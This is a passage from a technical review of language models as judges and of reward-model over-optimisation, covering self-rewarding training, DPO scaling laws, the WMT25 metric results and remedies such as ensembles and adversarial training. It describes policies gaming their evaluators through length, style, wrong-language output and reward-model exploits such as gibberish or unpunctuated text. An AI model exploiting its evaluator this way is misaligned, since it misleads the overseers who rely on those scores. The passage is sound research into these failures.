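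A high self-bias could also mean that a model is lenient towards all text. To test this, Xu and colleagues had models score translations from another system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the translations at first, but their bias rose after they rephrased them in their own style. The rephrasing also lowered the translations' true quality, which the models' scores did not reflect, so a preference for their own style may not fully explain the rise. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) used a different measure and found self-preference in every image-and-text model it tested as a judge.

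Refinement worked with outside feedback. When InstructScore, an error detector, gave the models the location, type and severity of each error, BLEURT scores rose over five rounds for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. GPT-4 eventually corrected the rats to "4-month-old mice". However, InstructScore had access to the reference translation, so this experiment shows the effect of nearly ideal feedback. LLMRefine achieved its gains with a detector that did not use a reference.

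Larger models were also less prone to self-bias. With LLaMA2 70B, self-bias levelled off after the fifth round, but it kept growing with the 7B and 13B versions. Stronger models don't always correct more of their mistakes, however. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected a higher share of their own errors, apparently because the stronger models' errors were deeper.

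### Finding faults and fixing them

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and GPT-4.1 judges which items an answer meets. In self-refinement, the model tries to improve its answer over five turns without feedback and may stop early. In guided refinement, it is told after each turn which items it missed. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every item.

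| Model | First turn | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points, and 20 of the 34 got worse. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70 per cent shorter after the first turn, and in one published example it mostly confirmed its previous answer. Law was an exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With guidance, 11 models passed 90 per cent. In the paper's results, DeepSeek-R1 was the only open-weight model of at least 70 billion parameters to do so, although the paper says that most models of that kind did.

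Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix faults but struggle to find them. However, they also gave two models the whole checklist without saying which items their answers had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2 per cent, gaining about two-thirds as much as with full guidance. Much of the difficulty was therefore not knowing the marking criteria, rather than overlooking errors. The researchers also derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item may reveal the missing content.

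A model may be unable to fix an error that has been identified, as happened with small models even when they had guidance. *CCTU*, a 2026 benchmark of tool use, gave models detailed feedback whenever they broke a constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 per cent of its errors, more than any other model tested, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19 per cent.

### When the first answer was right

A model that reconsiders its answers may also replace correct ones with wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

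BoolQ, one of the tasks, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that notices a wrong answer also knows the right one. When Llama 3.1 70B reconsidered its answers, it corrected 122 wrong answers and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. About 43 per cent of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with only 11 per cent of all its first answers. The model therefore had some ability to find its errors, but it would have been more accurate if it had kept every first answer.

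The net effect also depends on how often the first answer is right:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · R − a · H

Here a is the initial accuracy, R is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B had an R of 35 per cent and an H of 5.4 per cent, and lost 1.1 points. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B had the same R and a much higher H of 19.1 per cent, yet gained 25.5 points. The results differ because the larger model started at 89 per cent accuracy and the smaller one at only 17 per cent. A score of 17 per cent is very low for this model, so some of the gain may have come from working that the first prompt failed to elicit and the second attempt supplied.

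With the same R, a model that starts at 95 per cent loses accuracy if revision makes more than 1.8 per cent of its correct answers wrong. Self-refinement can therefore help less as models improve, even if they become no worse at evaluating themselves. Zhang also trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to attempt a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, this turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. The results are exploratory, and the classifiers were trained on questions with known answers, so the method relied on outside information.

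### Training on self-awarded scores

In OAIF, a separate judge usually labels the training pairs. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the policy label its own. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. Each round of self-training then went as follows:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current policy writes four responses to each prompt.
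3. The same policy scores each response out of 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity, three times over, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the next version of the policy on these pairs.

The next table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, the average response length, and how often the model's scores put two responses in the same order as human rankings.

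| Version | Win rate (%) | Response length | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| After one round | 15.4 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the responses, and these win rates are not corrected for length. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later versions, though people, like automatic evaluators, can favour long answers. Gains in mathematics and logical reasoning were small.

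The initial scoring examples, which the researchers had checked against human rankings, raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent. Two rounds of self-training, without further examples of judging, then added only 3 points.

### Training the judge alongside the writer

If a model improves only at writing responses, it may soon be unable to tell good responses from better ones when it acts as the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore adds a third role, in which the model evaluates its own judgements. After writing responses and scoring them repeatedly, the model compares pairs of these judgements to decide which is more accurate. The resulting preference pairs are used to train it as a judge. To control length, the researchers chose the shortest high-scoring response as the winner and the longest low-scoring response as the loser.

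The comparison between this method and self-rewarding started both from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used the same kind of length control. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the original model scored 22.9 per cent.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

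Responses stayed at about 2,000 characters, so the gains did not come from length. Meta-rewarding's final 3.9-point lead over self-rewarding is harder to attribute to judge training, because the researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and the lead was 0.6 points after the third. In the fourth round, they used a stronger length-control setting for meta-rewarding than for self-rewarding.

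Training the judge also inflated its scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the model in its third role preferred the higher one 63 per cent of the time at first and 98 per cent after a round of training. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses. In its third role, the model also increasingly favoured whichever judgement came first, and the researchers say this position bias hindered further improvement in the third round. The model's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

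*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's work between two models. A Qwen3-8B model learns to write both responses and a rubric for each question, and a fixed Qwen3-1.7B judge scores the responses against the rubric. GRPO trains the policy on those scores. A rubric receives a reward if it helps the judge prefer a current response to one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. For each source of rewards, the table shows the average result on 12 benchmarks and how accurately the source identified better responses on RewardBench 2.

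| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 (%) | Trained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 86.4 | 59.7 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 66.7 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 67.5 |
| Rubric writer trained first, then policy | 46.0 | 68.3 |
| Both trained in alternation | 46.0 | 69.3 |

Training both together beat training them in sequence by 1 point, but other settings mattered as much. Alternating every 2 steps instead of every 50 lowered the result to 67.9. Building the preference pairs in three ways, which the paper describes as its default, gave 67.8, while the 69.3 came from using only the comparison with earlier responses. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was evidently a poor predictor of an evaluator's usefulness for training.

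Li and colleagues also found that the rubrics became more concrete. A mathematics rubric might give most of its weight to stating "the correct maximum area of 144". This makes the small judge's task easy, but the rubric writer has to solve the problem first. If its answer is wrong, the rubric will reward the policy for making the same mistake. Treating newer responses as better has a similar weakness, because if the policy is getting worse, the rubric writer would learn to reward worse responses.

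*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) applies joint training to models that act in simulated environments. At each step, the model writes guidance for itself that also serves as a reward. This method beat strong GRPO baselines, while a version that learned the guidance offline gave unstable gains.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Writing and judging can't be measured on a common scale, so most of the evidence that judging is easier is indirect. OAIF supports the claim because a small judge improved a larger policy. Self-Refine supports it for tasks with visible criteria, such as including a list of words. For translation from Yoruba, judging requires much of the same knowledge as translating, and the models approved their own mistakes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an "illusory" gap between generation and verification among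 the reasons self-refinement fails. It also describes CURE, a method that trains one model to solve problems, criticise its solutions and try again. The trained model could improve its answers without an outside critic, so training can partly teach self-criticism.

A model can also improve without any new information if it already favours the right answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified form of self-rewarding in which the reward is the model's log-probability for its own response. Under the standard objective, with β = 1 and the current model as the reference, the best policy squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent and a wrong one 40 per cent, the right answer rises to 69 per cent after one round and 84 after two. If the right answer starts at 40 per cent, it falls to 16 after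 two rounds. The training makes the model more consistent in both cases, but helps only in the first.

Few self-trained evaluators rely on the model alone. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many still depend on supervised fine-tuning, human-written prompts or human-designed judging formats, as the scoring examples for Llama 2 did.

Training can tolerate a weaker judge than refinement can. If a judge labels 60 of 100 pairs correctly and its mistakes are random, the 40 wrong labels roughly cancel 40 of the right ones, and the remaining 20 still push the policy in the right direction. In refinement, a single wrong verdict can immediately make the text worse. But consistent mistakes don't cancel in training, so a judge that always favours longer answers will make them longer in every round.

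## What goes wrong when a model is optimised hard against its evaluator?

An evaluator's score reflects both the quality of a text and the evaluator's own error, so choosing the highest score selects for both. Suppose a model writes 16 outputs whose true quality has a variance of 1, and the evaluator adds random error, also with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning output scores about 2.5 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a gain is real:

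real gain = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

In this example, half of the gain, about 1.25, is real. A perfect evaluator would have found an output 1.77 better than average. If the error had a variance of 4, the selected output would score 3.9 above average but be only 0.8 better. A less accurate evaluator therefore makes the measured gain larger even though the real gain is smaller.

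Refinement makes the same kind of selection one revision at a time. Suppose a text contains one error and each revision has a 20 per cent chance of correcting it. The detector misses a remaining error 30 per cent of the time but never raises a false alarm. If revision continues until the detector finds no error, each round has a 20 per cent chance of stopping on a corrected text and a 24 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.3) of stopping on an uncorrected one. About 55 per cent of the returned texts (0.24 / 0.44) therefore still contain the error.

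Training also selects for high scores, because each preference pair rewards the higher-scoring response. Random errors largely cancel out during training, but a consistent bias, such as one towards longer responses, does not, and its effects carry over to prompts the evaluator never saw. Zhang and colleagues suspected a feedback loop of this kind in *CROCO*, though they did not test for it.

Random error alone makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score, but doesn't turn it into a loss. In the first example, the best of 64 outputs scores 3.3 above average but is only 1.7 better in quality, which is still an improvement on the best of 16. For quality to fall, the evaluator has to become less accurate as optimisation continues.

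### How quality rises and then falls

Collecting enough human judgements to track true quality throughout training is too expensive for most researchers, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of n responses, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

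Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

best of n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient α determines how steeply quality rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in DPO.) Choosing the best of n responses gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 4 nats for 148 responses and 9 for 22,000. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in quality peaks at 1.0 with the best of 148 and drops to 0.75 with the best of 22,000. If β were half as large, the gain with 22,000 responses would be 1.9 and still rising.

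Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. β fell roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

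They attribute the two coefficients to different faults. Random error in the proxy lowers α, so real gains lag behind the score from the start. They link β mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. The experiment can't show how far human labels depart from what people want, because a model supplied the labels.

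Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence. Their reasoning extends the selection example. The best of N normal draws lies at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean on average. Since M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, they can't support a better choice than the best of those. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1 million doubles its logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 41 per cent. Once K exceeds this limit, further divergence brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion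 parameters, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

Newer language models show the same rise and fall. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and also served as the proxy that scored them, while Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. Training against the proxy raised the expert's score at first, then lowered it within a few hundred steps. The best checkpoint achieved only 8 per cent of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores. The figure was 39 per cent when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote research plans and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert's score peaked at a different point in each run, and the researchers found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

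### DPO, IPO and SLiC

DPO, IPO and SLiC have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they show the same pattern of over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation data set. They tried seven penalty strengths for each loss and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the data set. Win rates rose as the policy diverged from the reference model, up to a point, and then declined.

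With a weak penalty, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The decline began during the first pass through the data, so memorising repeated pairs can't explain it. Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute it to the loss constraining the policy too little. Many policies can order the same training pairs correctly, including some that give high probability to poor responses outside the data.

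The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO, which penalises overshooting its target margin, kept the policy closer to the reference. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so these results don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

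The usual training statistics were of little use for detecting over-optimisation. With DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at ordering preference pairs was almost unrelated to its win rate, and with IPO the two were related only because larger models did better on both. A fall in the probability of the preferred responses was not a reliable warning sign either, because win rates improved at first as the probability fell and declined only later.

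Fresh responses don't prevent over-optimisation. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, performance eventually fell with online IPO as well as with offline IPO.

### Length, style and the wrong language

Length is the most familiar feature that policies exploit. Gao and colleagues report that, in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which responses kept getting longer during DPO training even after the win rate stopped improving.

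They also measured how well length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward for a response. Length was a much better predictor in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and better under a strong KL penalty than a weak one. They argue that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features. Adding a length penalty to the loss raised length-corrected win rates but did not stop over-optimisation, so the policy must have been exploiting other features as well.

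Training can encourage confident wording and neat formatting in the same way, though these are harder to measure. If the people who labelled the preference data tended to choose confident answers with headings and bullet points, a reward model may learn to reward those features whether or not the content is correct. In extreme cases the text breaks down, as in one of the story-writing runs with Qwen3-8B, where responses became extremely long and switched between languages, and the expert's score fell sharply.

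*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Yan and colleagues in which models optimised for the translation metric BLEURT could produce absurd translations with high scores. Other translation metrics give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language.

The 2025 WMT translation task asked for Egyptian Arabic, but many systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), metrics that work without a reference would probably miss this mistake, because they usually don't take the target language as an input. The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, first, but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Optimising for metrics need not have caused the failure, since general-purpose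 models such as AyaExpanse-8B did just as badly, but a policy can't learn to write the right variety from a metric that doesn't distinguish between the two.

### When the judge resembles the training evaluator

A second evaluator exposes the errors of the first only if it doesn't share them. In the example at the start of this section, the top-scoring of 16 outputs was rated 2.5 above average, but its true quality was 1.25 above average. The table shows the score a second evaluator would give that output on average, for different correlations between the two evaluators' errors, assuming the errors have equal variance.

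| Correlation between the judges' errors | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The BPO experiments correspond to the last row, because the same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

Pombal and colleagues call this problem metric interference. They had Tower-v2-7B translate each English text into Chinese 20 times and used a metric to choose one translation. The method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, compares each candidate with the others and keeps the one that scores best on average. They then scored the chosen translations with several metrics.

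| Translation chosen by | COMET-22 | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (most likely token at each step) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

Choosing translations with either COMET-22 or BLEURT clearly improved the score on that metric and also raised the MetricX score, but slightly lowered the score on the other metric. The score on chrF, a character-based measure, fell by more than 3 points. We can't read that fall simply as a loss of quality, because chrF may be biased against translations chosen using a neural metric.

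The distortion is clearer in individual translations. Translations chosen with COMET-22 gained almost 2 COMET points on average even when their chrF did not change. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though by less. Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT 2024.

They also tested using metrics to select training data. They trained Gemma-2B on sets of 80,000 translations drawn from a pool of 10 million, choosing each set at random or with one of three metrics. Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection. By most metrics, filtered data was still better than random data, so the improvement was probably real, but the metrics couldn't show which filter was best. They did not test preference training, although they cite similar findings by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues for CPO.

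Two judges can also share a preference for long answers. AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate uses a regression to estimate how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as its opponent's. In the TR-DPO experiments, this correction removed most of one model's gain. The correction adjusts only for length, so a preference for confident wording or neat formatting can still inflate the win rate.

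### Metric rankings and human rankings

The annual WMT translation task allows a larger test, because people rate many of the systems that the metrics rank. In 2024, a Tower-v2 system that chose its translations with COMET came first on metrics for every language pair, but human raters did not agree. Switching to another metric would hardly have helped, because Pombal and colleagues found that xCOMET and MetricX agreed with human judgements slightly less well than COMET did in pairwise comparisons of this system with others.

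In 2025, the WMT organisers combined up to five evaluators: xCOMET-XL, MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and two LLM judges prompted with GEMBA-ESA. Before the human results were ready, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some participants had optimised for these metrics. Some had used GEMBA-ESA directly as a reward model.

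Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every human-rated language pair except English-Bhojpuri. Human raters put it in the leading group for only three of the 16 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in that group for 14. The table gives human scores out of 100 for six pairs where Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
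| English-Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| English-Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English-Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English-Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English-Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English-Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The organisers suggest that the likely reason is how Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained. Its developers used GRPO with rewards from xCOMET-XXL and from DeepSeek V3 with a GEMBA prompt, both closely related to evaluators in the automatic ranking. Several other systems also did better on automatic metrics than in human evaluation, and the developers of at least some of them had used metrics in training or reranking. This evidence is circumstantial because nobody compared Shy-hunyuan-MT with a version trained without those rewards.

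Training on metrics may still have been useful. Human raters rated Shy-hunyuan-MT best in 10 language pairs among openly released systems with at most 20 billion parameters. Most of its human scores were also good for its size, which suggests that its lead on metrics was partly real and partly inflated. Another paper in *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* introduces Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO that uses a quality-estimation model in place of human preferences. The paper reports improvements in both automatic metrics and human evaluation, including for languages to which the method had not been applied.

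In 2025, the organisers also used the metrics to help choose which systems people would rate. They could have people evaluate only about 18 systems per language pair, so the raters may never have seen a good system that the metrics underrated. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system in 2026.

### Detectors and metrics with the same teachers

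Two evaluators with different designs can still share blind spots if they learned from the same human annotations. The *LLMRefine* detector learned from errors that annotators had marked in earlier WMT rounds. MetricX, which measured the improvement in *LLMRefine*'s translations, belongs to a family of metrics trained on WMT human ratings. If the annotators regularly overlooked a kind of mistake, the detector would leave it in the text and MetricX might not penalise it. This concern is realistic because most of the errors that Popov and colleagues' linguists marked were missing from the original WMT annotations.

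Testing the error detectors doesn't solve the problem. WMT25 (2025) graded them against the MQM and ESA annotations from its translation task, so a detector that reproduces the annotators' omissions can score better than one that finds the errors they missed. For *LLMRefine*, human comparisons provide a partial check. Annotators preferred the refined translations far more often than the originals, so shared training data can't fully explain the gains.

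### Are error detectors harder to exploit?

Pombal and colleagues provide a small test of whether an evaluator that has to point to specific errors is harder to exploit than one that gives only a score. They chose among Chinese-English translations with InstructScore, which lists individual errors, and with Prometheus 2, an LLM judge that grades the whole text.

| Translation chosen by | InstructScore | Prometheus 2 | COMET-22 | chrF |
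|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | −6.07 | 3.54 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| InstructScore | −4.86 | 3.66 | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| Prometheus 2 | −5.99 | 4.06 | 80.78 | 46.99 |

Choosing translations with InstructScore raised their InstructScore by 1.21 points but lowered both COMET-22 and chrF. Choosing with Prometheus 2 had the same effect, with only slightly larger falls. InstructScore's error marking therefore did not prevent interference, though without human ratings the experiment can't show whether the translations got worse. It also tested selection among finished translations, not training.

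The policy also exploited the fine-grained rewards of Wu and colleagues during training, copying from its sources once the relevance reward was removed. Dividing quality into separate error types protects only against the types the evaluator covers.

Detailed feedback helped in the story-writing experiments, where it took the form of written assessments rather than marked spans. The researchers trained one proxy to reproduce the expert's full assessments and another to predict only the expert's scores. The policy over-optimised more quickly against the score-only proxy, and that proxy's agreement with the expert fell rapidly as training continued.

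## What keeps over-optimisation in check?

Some remedies limit how far training can move the policy, usually with a KL penalty, and others make the evaluator harder to exploit.

The effect of the KL penalty depends on β, the amount of reward it subtracts per nat of drift from the reference model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set β to 0.0001, so a response that had drifted 200 nats lost only 0.02 points of reward. The true quality of their first policies collapsed beyond roughly that divergence. With β = 0.1, the same response would have lost 20 points, which would probably have ruled out most useful changes too. The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the text has improved, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that it worked much like stopping training early. If the developer keeps updating the reference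 model, the penalty limits drift only within each round.

### Stopping on trusted labels

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint that does best on trusted labels, since the evaluator's own score can't identify it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton used a strong language model as the trusted expert and checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps. The timing of peak performance varied, so a stopping point from one run may not suit the next.

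The main burden is collecting the expert's grades. In most of the experiments, each check used 100 grades, so a 1,000-step run with a check every 50 steps would need 2,000 grades. When the expert graded one story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. This variation alone gives an average of 100 grades a standard error of about half a point, and differences between stories add to it.

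Early stopping also can't raise the peak, which was low when Qwen3-8B graded its own stories.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If evaluators make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of them. Suppose J evaluators each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error variance of the average score:

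σ² · [ 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J ]

The next table applies it to the earlier example, in which an evaluator chooses the best of 16 outputs and quality and error each have a variance of 1. A perfect evaluator would raise quality by 1.77.

| Evaluators | Correlation of errors | Real gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.25 |

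Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more at the same correlation never makes them equivalent to more than two. The diversity of an ensemble therefore matters more than its size. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward-model training.

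A pessimistic score penalises disagreement within an ensemble of evaluators. The developer takes the lowest score, or subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. But a fault that all the evaluators share causes no disagreement. If they all give two extra points for headings, their scores are exactly what they would be if headings really made a text two points better. Afrin and Shihab use this to prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error.

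An outside judge can reveal an error that the whole ensemble shares, but the judge's own random errors will look like shared errors too. The paper therefore proposes using two trusted sources with independent errors, such as an exact check and a judge from outside the ensemble.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicted response quality. For ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so a penalty on disagreement would mostly add noise. The correlation was −0.70 for responses from a policy they had trained to produce answers that one model rated highly and the other rated badly. An ordinary run doesn't train the policy to cause disagreement, so the second figure doesn't show that disagreement would catch exploitation there.

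According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), earlier studies found that ensembles reduce exploitation of the reward model but don't eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues averaged reward models from successive rounds of training and got no better results than with the latest one alone. When they enlarged the reward models from 70 to 160 million parameters, averaging and worst-case scoring improved more than the other methods.

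Every member of an ensemble has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that use fewer resources, in which the members share most of their weights or the developer averages several models into one. It cites a comparison in which members with separate LoRA adapters were harder to exploit than members that differed only in their final layer. Sharing weights saves memory, but it probably also makes the members more likely to make the same errors.

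### Controlling length

In the Meta chat experiments, responses grew longer because the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards length. Lanchantin and colleagues name three possible remedies: training a less biased reward model, adding a length penalty to the loss, or correcting for length when choosing a checkpoint. They chose the third for its simplicity. It needed only about 470 extra prompts, on which they divided out the effect of length before comparing rewards.

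This method does not change training, so responses still get longer. It also relies on the reward model that the policy has been exploiting, so it will not catch a preference for confident wording or neat formatting. A penalty in the loss acts during training, but it did not stop over-optimisation in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments. In OAIF, too much pressure for brevity lowered quality.

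### Mixing in checkable tasks

A program that compares a final answer with a known solution does not reward style. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train on mathematics problems checked this way and chat prompts scored by the reward model, either in one run or one after the other. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | ArenaHard |
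|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

When chat training came last, the model lost all its gains in mathematics and ended below its starting level. Checkable tasks evidently protect a skill only while the model is still training on them.

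The effect on chat is less clear. Training on mathematics after chat raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 9 points, and the researchers suggest that the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and programming questions. The gains from combined training are harder to interpret, because the chat-only run used 1,000 prompts and the combined run drew on 50,000. None of these runs tracked chat quality against trusted labels, so we can't tell from them whether the mixture delays over-optimisation. The method also needs a large supply of problems with known answers, which translation and creative writing lack.

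### Training the evaluator on attacks

A developer can look for an evaluator's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write responses that a target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Its responses exposed faults in much larger models. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to text without punctuation, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to answers that only repeated the prompt. Human annotators agreed that the 8-billion-parameter model's response was the worse one in 79 per cent of cases for the 340B model, 83 per cent for the 70B and all cases for the 27B.

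When Llama 405B judged the same comparison for the 70B model, the success rate was only 24 per cent. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool LLM judges too. If so, a second automatic evaluator would have missed most of the problem.

One way to repair a reward model is to add about 1,000 attacking responses to its training data, each as the rejected half of a pair with an above-average ordinary response, then retrain it from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Other models acting as judges rated policies trained on real preference data above their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a simulated setting, where a larger reward model defined true quality, the best policy was only slightly better than without the extra training, so the main benefit was that policies could safely train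 for longer.

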